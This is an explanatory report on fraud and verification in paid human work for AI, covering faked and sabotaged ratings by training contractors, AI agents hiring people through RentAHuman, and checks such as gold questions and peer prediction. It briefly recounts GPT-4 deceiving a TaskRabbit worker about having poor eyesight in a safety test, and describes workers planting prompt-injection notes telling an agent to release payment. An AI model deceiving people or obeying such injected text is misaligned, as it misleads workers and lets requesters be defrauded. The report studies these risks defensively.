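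Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the matter. The AI training companies ban the resale of accounts.

Excluding whole countries may have increased demand for such accounts. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many Kenyans responded because Remotasks, another Scale platform, had operated extensively in Kenya until it shut down in March 2024. Its closure left people who knew the work without their own access to it.

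### Pay, time targets and sudden removal

The Tom's Hardware article puts the pay on Project Lily at more than $50 an hour, for work that one reviewer called "very rote". Many people in related jobs earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a branch of the Communications Workers of America union) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week.

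About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone with the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours reduce the effective hourly wage from $15 to about $13.60, and eight reduce it to about $11.80.

Some employers also set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers given these estimates said they were often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These workers may give bad ratings without meaning to deceive. They also have more reason to use a chatbot, since it offers a way to meet the time target.

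The figures may not represent data workers in general. The union circulated the survey through social media and worker networks, where people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The union was also campaigning for better conditions, and Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) calls on data workers to join that campaign. The sample included search raters and content moderators as well as people who train chatbots.

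The respondents also described their jobs as insecure, and half had been with their current employer for a year or less. Mercor says it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI. Any risk of being wrongly removed gives workers less reason to work honestly, as wrongful rejection did on MTurk.

Under the incentive formula, good pay may not be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a one-hour task pays $50, using a chatbot saves effort worth $25, and a contractor who is caught loses the $50 and another $5,000 in future earnings. Cheating then pays only if reviewers catch fewer than about one fake in 200. But if the contractor expects the project to end tomorrow, there are no future earnings to lose, and cheating pays unless reviewers catch half the fakes. Projects do end abruptly. One of the Kenyans told AlgorithmWatch that he had worked on an Italian account until the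 project disappeared.

A small chance of being caught on each task adds up. If reviewers catch one fake in 200, someone who fakes 100 tasks has about a 39% chance of being caught at least once. Dismissals can therefore be frequent even if reviewers miss nearly every fake.

### Why honest disagreement can look like random clicking

When a task has a right answer, a requester can check a worker's answer against it. Ratings of tone or helpfulness have no right answer, so the requester has to compare them with other people's ratings. Suppose 100 contractors compare two replies. Ninety read carefully, and 63 of them prefer reply A while 27 prefer reply B. The other ten click at random, and five of them choose B. If the company punished everyone in the minority, 27 of the 32 people it punished would have given an honest opinion.

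Honest contractors are easier to distinguish from those who click at random when the company has a longer record of their choices. Suppose that 70% of careful raters prefer the same reply in each comparison, and the company knows which one. An honest contractor will choose that reply about 70% of the time, and a random clicker about 50%. Over ten comparisons, the two are easy to confuse, because the random clicker has a 38% chance of choosing the majority's reply six times or more, and the honest contractor has a 15% chance of choosing it five times or fewer. Over 100 comparisons, a cutoff of 60 would misclassify about 2% of each group.

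Counting how often a contractor agrees with the majority works less well when opinions are more evenly divided. If careful raters split 55 to 45, an honest contractor will agree with the majority only about 55 times in 100, which is too close to a random clicker's 50 to tell them apart reliably. A contractor with unusual but sincere tastes might score even lower. Unlike simple agreement counts, some scoring methods try to allow for honest minority views.

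The company may also have only one other rating to compare against. If honest raters split 70–30 between two answers, two of them will agree 58% of the time, while an honest rater and a random clicker will agree 50% of the time. Unclear rules reduce agreement further. The Project Lily reviewer quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, so two careful people could follow different instructions and give different ratings.

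Project Lily's written critiques give reviewers more to judge than a number would. A contractor who clicks at random would have to invent reasons for the choice, which takes effort, but a chatbot can produce plausible reasons in seconds. Contractors who used the same chatbot might also agree with one another more often than honest contractors do, so a check based on agreement could make them look like the most reliable raters on the project.

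### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. They said they either chose answers at random, without concentrating, or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. IBTimes Australia quotes them as saying it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but they doubted it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

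Picking the worst answer saves little effort compared with clicking at random, because the contractor has to read the answers first. The motive must be something other than saving effort, and better pay might not remove it. This is one anonymous person's account of their own behavior, so it is unknown how many contractors share that motive.

Each saboteur does about twice as much damage as someone who clicks at random. In the example where careful raters prefer reply A by 70% to 30%, the margin is 40 points. If 10% of contractors click at random, it shrinks to 36 points. If 10% always choose the reply they think is worse, it shrinks to 32, because each of them cancels out an honest rating as well as failing to supply one. In general, if a share *f* of contractors sabotage their ratings in this way:

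observed margin = (1 − 2*f*) × honest margin

A consistent saboteur is easier to catch than a random clicker, however. Over 100 such comparisons, the saboteur would side with the majority only about 30 times, compared with 50 for the random clicker. Someone who alternates between the two methods would do so about 40 times. These comparisons depend on several people rating the same replies. When only one person rates a conversation, no honest majority can outvote or expose a false rating.

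## AI agents that hire people

At companies that train AI models on contractors' work, people decide who gets hired and whether the work is good enough. An AI agent, a program that acts toward a goal with little supervision, can now make both decisions. In an early example, from a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers assisted GPT-4 during the test.

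RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened in early February 2026. Patricia Tani and the software engineer Alexander Liteplo founded it, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first jobs, including a $100 offer to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it and a request to collect a registered package from a post office.

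### How an agent hires someone

An agent can use the site through a programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the agent can either search workers' profiles by skill and location and message someone directly, or publish a task with a budget and wait for people to apply. People can also post tasks through the ordinary website.

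On RentAHuman, the requester specifies the task, its location and the proof the worker must send back, according to the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the requester has reviewed the proof, often photos, and approved the work. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the payment can go out automatically once the agent's own logic has confirmed that the task succeeded.

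GetterDone, a rival service, also has workers send photos or text for the agent to approve. But it limits how much the agent can spend and requires the agent's user to confirm every paid action, so a person can still stop a bad payment.

### Thousands of places and very few hires

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted programmatically, through the API or MCP, and the rest through the website.

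Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound because an agent can also operate the website through a browser. It is a lower bound for listings posted by software, but it may be too high for listings that an AI decided to post, since a person can write a script that uses the programming interface or tell a chatbot exactly what to post through MCP. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing each one but easy for a script.

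Workers had little chance of telling whether a person or an AI agent had posted a listing. The requester-type field on RentAHuman was "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. The students in Zurich lied more when they reported to a machine, but workers on RentAHuman may not know that they are reporting to one.

Many listings were for more than one worker, and some were for 500 people to follow a social media account. Together, the listings offered 12,049 places. The site's home page gave the same number as its total of "bounties", its word for listings, so it apparently counted each place as a separate listing. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* repeats a figure from *WIRED* of more than 11,000 job ads, which may come from the same count.

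Requesters filled very few of these places, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many. The figure in the text is 295, or 2.4% of the total, while one table gives a fill rate of 0.8%, which would be about 96 places. The paper also states that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled. That percentage seems to come from dividing the 295 places by the 303 listings, and it can't be true, since 168 listings were still open and another 50 had been cancelled.

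The total number of applications is 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because it equals the sum of the figures for the three channels. On either figure, there were at least 100 applications for every place filled.

Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no place recorded as filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters often got what they wanted from applicants and closed the listing without hiring anyone. That may explain some cases, but requesters can mark a listing as completed by hand, and some may have done so after losing interest or finding help elsewhere. The site's count of filled places may also have been wrong.

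At the end of May, a researcher searched two competing marketplaces and found one listing on the first and none on the second.

### How many of the workers exist

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. An investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* cast doubt on an earlier figure, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Artificial Studio sells AI image and video tools and advertises them at the end of the article, so its account deserves less weight than the newspaper's own report would.

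In this account, a business informatics researcher named Christopher Helm found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. In February he downloaded 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 of them duplicates. Two-thirds of the rest contained no further information, which leaves at most about 33,000 with any details. Every profile showed zero bookings.

Artificial Studio concludes that nobody had completed a single job, but the data may not support that. RentAHuman's programming interface handles direct bookings separately from listings, so the bookings column might leave out people hired after applying to a listing. Other outlets also mention a few paid jobs. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the chief executive of an AI startup was paid to check some software files for access keys, and Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone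 to bring more beer. These reports are also brief and second-hand, but they fit a site with very few hires better than one with none.

The article also calls the business a scheme to resell a valuable web address, citing a post in which Liteplo boasted about "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". The post could have been a joke, and the startup investor Y Combinator's directory page, *RentAHuman*, lists the company with Liteplo as its active founder.

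On that page, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of opening. Some of this may have come from the workers. According to Artificial Studio, they could pay $10 a month for a verification that was supposed to make agents more likely to see them, and none of the users Helm reached had ever received a job. It would take 2,000 workers paying this fee to produce all of the claimed revenue.

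Workers whose profiles show no bookings or reviews also have less reason to be honest, because if they fake a job they lose only that job's pay.

### What proof the listings asked for

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, recorded what requesters wanted workers to hand over. He collected 981 listings on May 31, 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and discarded advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything. Two people read every listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

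In 57.8% of the 779 remaining listings, requesters asked for written confirmation, which is the easiest proof to invent. They asked for photos in 37.1%, proof of identity in 30.9%, and video in about 27%. Proof of identity helps if the requester later wants to complain, but it doesn't show that the worker did anything.

Nearly half the listings required someone to do something in the physical world, but only 10.7% asked for evidence of where the worker had been. The true gap is hard to judge because a photo of a particular shopfront is also some evidence of location. The photo figure includes both photos meant to prove the work and photos that were the work itself, as when a requester wanted pictures of a street.

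The site's labels for requesters had become slightly more informative since February, and 72 of the listings now had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot.

| What the listing involved | All 779 listings | 72 labeled agent or bot | 676 labeled human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical-world action | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo proof | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks over time | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
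| Location proof | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Purchase, receipt or balance | 10.3% | 13.9% | 9.5% |

These differences may not be reliable. The 72 listings came from only 20 requester names. Either the requester or the platform supplied the labels, and no one verified them. Excluding the requester name with the most agent-labeled listings reversed the result for repeated checks, to 8.3% for agents and 16.6% for humans.

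YeckehZaare also found that 75.0% of listings from agents required physical action, location proof or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of listings from humans. But he chose this comparison after seeing the data, and 30 of the 72 agent-labeled listings were for research fieldwork, which naturally involves going outdoors. Without the fieldwork listings, chance could explain the difference. He presents it as a hypothesis for a future study.

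If this holds up, the requesters most likely to want physical work were also the least likely to ask where the worker had been. Only two of the 72 agent-labeled listings included that question.

Both studies examined what requesters asked for, not what workers handed in, so neither measured how often people hired by an AI fake the work. More than half of the listings in the May study had already been cancelled, so many may never have led to any work. The journalists' accounts of RentAHuman describe single jobs, so they can't provide a rate either. Rates of faking in surveys can't be used instead, because going somewhere to take a photo involves different effort and different checks.

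### Workers who don't deliver and requesters who don't pay

The *WIRED* reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to earn money on RentAHuman in February 2026. Joe Wilkins of the news site Futurism retells the experience in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, then $5, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but never heard back.

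He then applied to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110, and an agent accepted him almost immediately. When he learned that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup, he ignored the agent's next message. By the following day it had sent him ten messages, sometimes half an hour apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. It also wrote to his work email. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a third job, putting up flyers, also fell through.

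Rogers failed to do a job he had been accepted for, but he didn't fake it. The agent's persistence would have been useful with a forgetful worker but would have done little against a dishonest one, who could have answered the first message with "yes". To check that answer, the agent would have needed to hear from somebody else, such as the receptionist at Anthropic.

Requesters can also leave workers unpaid. For the February study, one of its two authors tested the site as a jobseeker by applying for a job that required following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. Escrow protects workers only after a requester agrees to hire them, so it did not help him, even though the requester had already gained a follower. Applicants could avoid this problem by waiting to be hired before doing the work, but with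 so many people competing for each place, some will do it first in the hope of standing out.

Gadget Review reports that the hiring site's most heavily promoted job, holding up promotional signs, was a contest that paid three people, while everyone else worked for nothing.

A worker who goes unpaid may not know whom to pursue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so someone else must be the party to the contract. That could be the agent's developer, the platform or the company that owns the account, and the law has not settled which.

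The requester may not even be an AI. Three people had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them through RentAHuman. According to Artificial Studio, all three told *Die Zeit* that they had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it through private messages on X. The newspaper also wrote to the bot on RentAHuman and waited more than a week for a reply, which suggests that a person was answering.

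Unpaid work makes faking more attractive, as wrongful rejections do on MTurk. A worker who thinks they probably won't be paid loses little by sending an old photo.

### A lobster release in Mexico

One job is unusually well documented because the agent and the worker both posted about it as it happened. In March 2026, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to put a wild-caught lobster back into the sea. Wilkins describes the episode in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*

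The agent's anonymous operators say it came up with the idea, emailed some of about 70 candidates and made almost all the decisions. They say they stepped in a few times to make sure the candidates would treat the lobster properly. The agent was a comedy project, so its operators had a reason to make it sound independent.

The agent chose Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator. He posted a picture of a lobster in a plastic tub, then rented a small boat and posted a picture of the release. The agent complained that he had sent photographs when they had agreed on video. Alvarez then uploaded diving footage of the lobster on the sea floor.

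The agent could not see the pictures or video, so its operators looked at them and described them to it. The agent wrote a complaint scolding Alvarez only after the operators noticed that the footage left out the moment of release and told it so.

The limit probably came from how the operators had set up the agent, since Claude models can read still images. But even if the agent had been able to view the footage, neither it nor its operators could have confirmed from it that the lobster underwater was the one from the tub, or that nobody caught it again ten minutes later. There is no sign that Alvarez faked anything, and he probably did the job, since he rented a boat and went diving for $270. But the operators believed him largely because faking it would have been so much trouble.

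Both sides documented the job in public, but outsiders cannot tell whether Alvarez was paid. The agent announced that it had released the $270 from escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days and had not been paid. The operators told Wilkins that they had sent the money and that the site might be at fault, because it "barely works for human users".

### What an AI can check for itself

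An AI payer is safest when it is buying a file. One early listing paid $5 for photos of things that an AI would find fascinating or confusing. The photo is the product, so the agent only has to look at it. An agent that hires a programmer can run the program, and one that pays for a public post can open the link, though it may need to check a week later that the post is still up.

When the work is physical, the file a worker submits is only evidence that the work was done. A phone usually stores the time, and often the coordinates, in each photo's metadata. An account named "Claude" on RentAHuman offered $10 for a photo of a glacier and asked the worker to leave the location data in. An agent can instantly read this data and compare it with a map. It can also compare the photo with earlier submissions to check whether a worker has used it before.

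These checks work best against careless fakes. Free software can rewrite a photo's metadata, and a worker can photograph a screen or use an image generator to produce the scene. Genuine photos may also look suspicious, because many messaging apps strip metadata and phones sometimes record the wrong location.

Suppose 10% of the photos are fake, and an automated check catches 40% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest photos. Then 6.6% of the photos it accepts are fake. Slightly more than half of the workers it rejects are honest, as in the earlier example of an LLM detector, and an agent that handles payment automatically would not pay them.

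A requester can guard against old photos by requiring the picture to show something that didn't exist before the job began, such as a code word written on paper. The worker then has to take a new picture or edit an old one convincingly. Even a new picture shows only one moment, so a courier can photograph a bag at the door and then leave with it.

Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers could also hide instructions to the agent in the results they return, a technique known as prompt injection. A worker might write in the confirmation, or in small print inside the photo, that the task has passed inspection and the agent should release the money. A badly protected agent might obey such a note, though a human requester would dismiss it. Mehta and Deshkumar found no worker doing this on RentAHuman.

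### Asking somebody else

The best evidence often comes from a person who wanted the job done. An agent named "Clawdia" asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The man would know if nobody turned up, and the same goes for the beer at the convention. An agent doesn't need to examine photos if someone it trusts is there to receive the service and has no reason to lie.

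An AI agent can hire a second worker to inspect the first one's job, but the second worker may cheat too. If the agent has a quarter of its jobs inspected, and a fifth of the inspectors approve the job without going to see it, the agent catches 20% of the fakes (a quarter of four-fifths). If an inspection pays half as much as a job, the inspections add 12.5% to the wage bill.

In the earlier survey example, a worker with a throwaway account profited from faking unless the requester caught more than 75% of fakes. With these inspectors, the AI would have to inspect about 94% of jobs to catch that many. Lazy inspectors are also hard to spot from their reports, because if most workers are honest, an inspector who never went to check can report that all is well and usually be right.

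The AI could ask both workers for a detail that only a visitor would know and compare their answers. That works if neither can find the detail another way. A system called GroundAssist posted seven listings on RentAHuman that asked people to phone an organization. One asked them to confirm the opening hours of a public institution and report the number they dialed, the time of the call and the hours. Software collected the results, and no person reviewed them.

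A worker could have copied the phone number and opening hours from the institution's website and made up the time of the call. Two workers who did this would report the same number and hours, so comparing their answers wouldn't expose them. Their answers would be wrong only if the website was out of date, and that possibility is the main reason to pay someone to phone. The AI could catch them by asking the institution whether anyone had called, but it could then ask about the hours too, without hiring anyone.

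### What it has to take on trust

Some tasks leave no evidence to check. Semafor mentions a listing that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. A worker could invent a believable number, and a second count wouldn't expose this, because pigeons move and two honest counts would differ. The worker also reports the hours, so the AI has to trust the worker about both the count and the time billed.

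The AI has no benchmark like the one in the coin-toss experiments, because nobody knows how many pigeons an honest worker should find. An AI that hired many counters over several weeks could look for people whose numbers never varied or were suspiciously round. That would catch careless fabrications but miss anyone who made the numbers look natural.

The AI also has to trust workers about how they did a job when the result doesn't show it. If it pays someone to ask 20 passersby for their opinion of a product, the worker or a chatbot could have written the 20 opinions it receives. Recordings would help, though a worker could record friends, and passersby might object to being recorded.

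A person hiring from another country would have the same photos and the same doubts. Human employers often deal with those doubts by visiting or by sending someone they have known for years. An AI agent can't visit, and on a site where most profiles are empty, it has no such person to send.

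## What pay, checks and identity controls achieve

In the incentive formula, a worker gains by faking when *c*, the effort saved, exceeds *p*(*w* + *V*), where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *w* and *V* are the pay and future earnings at stake. A requester who can't visit a worker can still raise *w* by paying more and *p* by checking the work. Identity controls protect *V* by making a lost account harder to replace.

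### Higher pay

The formula implies that a raise alone does little to deter faking. In the earlier example of a $2 survey, faking paid if the requester caught fewer than 15% of fakes. Doubling the pay lowers that threshold only to 12.5%. The raise matters more for throwaway accounts, where the threshold falls from 75% to 37.5%, but few requesters catch even that share of fakes. If nobody checks, a worker who cares only about money has no reason to do the task rather than fake it, whatever the wage.

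Mason and Watts (2009) tested higher pay on MTurk. They paid a fixed amount per task and let people do as many tasks as they liked. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks, but the quality of their work was no better. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't make them more careful. The payment method mattered more than the amount, since workers who had to meet a quota did better work for less money than workers on a piece rate.

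Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* reports a later experiment in which higher pay did not always produce more or better work, and made labels less accurate. This evidence is weaker because the researchers struggled to recruit enough people and had to change the experiment's purpose.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that higher pay can improve work. They offered 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling errors. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra $1 whatever they did, and others that they would get it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more errors than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, bringing total pay to $0.97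 per worker instead of $1.50, because not everyone earned it.

The researchers also told half the workers that they were guaranteed the 50 cents if they found a single error. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors. Fear of rejection had apparently made people work harder, as the formula predicts, although workers may also have taken the guarantee as a sign that the requester didn't care much about quality.

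Ho and colleagues use this fear to explain why their results differ from earlier ones. When a task is easy or the instructions show how much work is enough, workers have no reason to do more for higher pay. But when they are unsure what the requester will accept, a larger payment gives them more to lose by doing too little.

### When a bonus improves the work

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on other tasks.

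| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | Yes | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes | More correct answers than with any other payment scheme tested |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear improvement |
| Transcribing speech with a heavy accent | No | No clear improvement |

Workers copied 95% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but a bonus can't help people who don't understand the accent. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small trial first to see whether people who spend longer on the task do it better. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

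A five-cent bonus made little difference to the proofreading, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found. Workers did better when they had to find 25% or 75% of the errors others found, but not clearly better when they had to find all of them, perhaps because some gave up. A target of "at least 5 errors" worked much worse than 25%, though 25% of 20 errors is also five. Workers didn't know how many errors there were, so those with the percentage target may have kept looking to be safe.

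These experiments measured effort rather than honesty, since a worker who finds eight errors instead of nine hasn't lied. A bonus can even encourage lying if workers report their own results, as the coin-toss experiments showed. Ho and colleagues could pay for actual performance only because they had planted the errors and knew where they were.

### Spot checks and gold questions

A gold question works the same way as a planted error. The requester mixes tasks with known answers into the ordinary ones, and the worker can't tell which are which. A spot check does the same job after the work is in, when the requester picks some of it at random and redoes it. If a share *f* of a worker's tasks is fake and the requester checks *k* of them, then:

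chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Ten checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one fake from a worker who fakes 20% of tasks, but only a 40% chance if the worker fakes 5%. In the second case, the requester would need 59 checks to raise the chance to 95%.

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a fake and never fails an honest answer, which is too optimistic. Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions and honest workers get 5% wrong. A worker who guesses on a fifth of the questions will guess right half the time, and so get 14% wrong overall. If the requester dismisses anyone who misses one of ten gold questions, 78% of these guessers lose the job, but so do 40% of honest workers. If the requester allows one mistake, only 9% of honest workers lose the job, but 58% of the guessers keep it.

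More gold questions would separate the two groups better, but someone has to produce the answers. If a worker gets 20 cents a label and an expert charges $1 to check one, checking a tenth of the labels adds 50% to the bill. Reusing gold questions saves money, but workers who tell each other how to pass screeners can share those answers too.

In the handwriting task, Ho and colleagues told workers in the bonus group that they would check one of the two texts, but not which one. Workers had to do both properly to be sure of the bonus, while the requester needed only one correct transcription to check against. The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy in this task, so the experiment doesn't show how well such uncertainty deters faking.

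Gold questions also can't catch someone who pastes every question into a chatbot that answers them correctly. For opinions and personal experiences, the requester has no right answer to compare with.

### Giving the same task to several workers

A requester who doesn't know the correct answer to a question can ask several workers and take the majority's answer. Suppose three workers each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Using five workers would raise this to 94.2%, but would cost five times as much in wages as using one.

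If one of three workers clicks at random, the accuracy gained by hiring three is lost. The majority is right if both of the other workers are right (64%), or if only one of them is right and the random clicker agrees (16%). The total is 80%, the same accuracy as one honest worker, who costs a third as much.

If all three workers paste in the same model's answer, they always agree, but they are right only as often as the model. With a model that is right 80% of the time, they are wrong on one question in five, whereas three independent workers who agree are right 98.5% of the time in this example. Two copiers are enough to outvote an honest worker. If the honest worker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, that worker will be in the minority on 32% of questions and right on half of those. A requester who refuses to pay the minority would then withhold pay from the only worker who did the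 job.

Honest workers can also make the same mistake, for instance when a blurry photo misleads them all, and one person may control several accounts. In either case, the formula overestimates accuracy.

Requesters can also pay workers for predicting other workers' answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports an MTurk experiment in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on these predictions. But a worker who expects the others to use ChatGPT can predict their answers by using it too.

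### Scoring workers when nobody knows the answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect such copying in multiple-choice tasks, where there is no text for a detector to examine. Their method builds on peer prediction methods, which score workers by comparing their answers with other people's.

If only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who labels every comment "not toxic" without reading will agree with almost everyone, so counting how often workers agree isn't enough to catch them. An older method takes how often two workers' answers match on the same comment and subtracts how often they match on different comments. The lazy worker matches other people equally often in both cases, so scores about zero. Honest workers match more often on the same comment because they are reacting to what it says.

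This correction fails when several workers use a chatbot, because their answers on the same comment also match. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the requester first ask a language model the questions and group the questions by its answers, then compare workers only within each group.

Suppose a model has labeled a pile of comments toxic, and careful people would agree with 80% of those labels. Honest workers each judge a comment correctly 80% of the time. Two honest workers agree 68% of the time when they judge the same comment, but only about 56% of the time when they judge different comments from the pile. Their score is the difference, about 12 points. A worker who copies the model calls every comment in the pile toxic, so they match an honest worker 68% of the time in both comparisons and score zero. Honest workers score above zero because they independently notice which comments the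 model got wrong.

#### What the method assumes

A guarantee against every kind of cheating requires that, within each pile, the cheats' chatbot answers have almost no remaining connection with the truth or with each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking each of five language models the same questions three times. They found that the requirement generally wasn't met, because separate sets of answers from the same model were still connected after the sorting.

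A weaker condition generally held. Within a pile, human answers were more closely related to one another than to a model's, provided the requester and the cheats used the same model. This is enough to deal with workers who answer some questions honestly and click at random or copy a chatbot on the rest. It is not guaranteed to work against workers who answer every question carefully and then blend in the chatbot's answers, though they save no effort by doing so.

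#### How well it worked

For the test, the researchers took real workers' judgments of social media comments and of pairs of chatbot answers, and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

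| What workers judged | Simple agreement | Older correction | Correction after sorting by GPT-4's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a comment was hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Whether a comment was offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whether a comment was toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which chatbot answer was better | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting worked only slightly better than the older correction on the comments but much better on the chatbot answers, the kind of judgment that AI companies pay contractors for. The researchers varied the mix of cheats. In the worst tenth of cases for the chatbot answers, the older correction scored 0.43 or less, and cheats tended to outscore real workers. The equivalent cutoff for sorting was 0.77.

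Even a value of 0.85 means the cheat scores higher in about 15% of such pairs. Some real workers also scored below the average cheat. Their questions may have been unusually difficult, or they may have cheated too. Zhang and colleagues had to assume that everyone in the original data was honest.

The test also favored the method because the cheats and the requester both used GPT-4. A requester who doesn't know which model workers are using can score them against several models and keep the lowest score. Older methods can do better when only a few workers cheat or when the cheats all use different models. The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If the model is better at the task than the workers, they may score well for making the same mistakes as one another.

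### Choosing where to recruit

Requesters can avoid some of this checking by hiring from a better pool of workers. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, gave the same survey to about 500 Americans from each of several sources in September 2020, without quality filters. The sources included opt-in panels from Qualtrics and Dynata. To test honesty, the survey included number puzzles, one of them impossible, and paid about 10 cents for each puzzle that respondents said they had solved.

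| Source | Passed both attention checks | Understood both sets of instructions | Claimed to have solved the impossible puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific | 69% | 81% | 16% |
| MTurk | 46% | 42% | 45% |
| Qualtrics | 23% | 52% | 22% |
| Dynata | 22% | 51% | 31% |

The panel members paid less attention than MTurk workers but made fewer false claims about the puzzle. Some false claims may have been careless clicks rather than lies, since people who failed the attention checks made more of them.

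Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) objected to an early version of the paper, which had called the use of other platforms a "market failure". CloudResearch's team also complained that the researchers had switched off many of its filters. The published paper added a second study with filters on. CloudResearch and Prolific both did well in it, and MTurk still did badly. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) corrected some of that study's figures on dishonesty without changing this conclusion.

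*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) had no funding from any of the companies. It classed respondents as high-quality if they passed at least four of five attention checks, had a unique location and IP address, didn't rush, wrote nothing meaningless and didn't say their own data were poor.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Remembered which video they had seen | Cost per respondent | Cost per high-quality respondent |
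| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTurk | 26% | 52% | $1.15 | $4.36 |
| MTurk with CloudResearch's filters | 62% | 82% | $1.24 | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 68% | 83% | $1.29 | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | 75% | $4.35 | $8.17 |
| Students earning course credit | 53% | 73% | None | None |

Answers to the video question suggest that the 26% figure for MTurk is roughly right. It could seem too low because nearly half of the workers there shared a location with someone else, which strangers in one city can do innocently. But the video question had three possible answers, so anyone who hadn't watched had a one-in-three chance of guessing right. If everyone who didn't remember guessed, only about 28% of the MTurk sample knew which video they had seen, compared with about 75% on Prolific.

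The first two rows are the best evidence of what vetting can do, because both groups came from MTurk. CloudResearch's filters more than doubled the share of high-quality respondents for nine cents more per person. Part of that gain was automatic, because the filters blocked duplicate addresses and suspicious locations, and the researchers used the same criteria to judge quality. But the filters can't have directly improved people's memory of the video. The filters made the difference, because in Peer and colleagues' first study, workers hired through CloudResearch with the filters off did about as badly as other MTurk workers.

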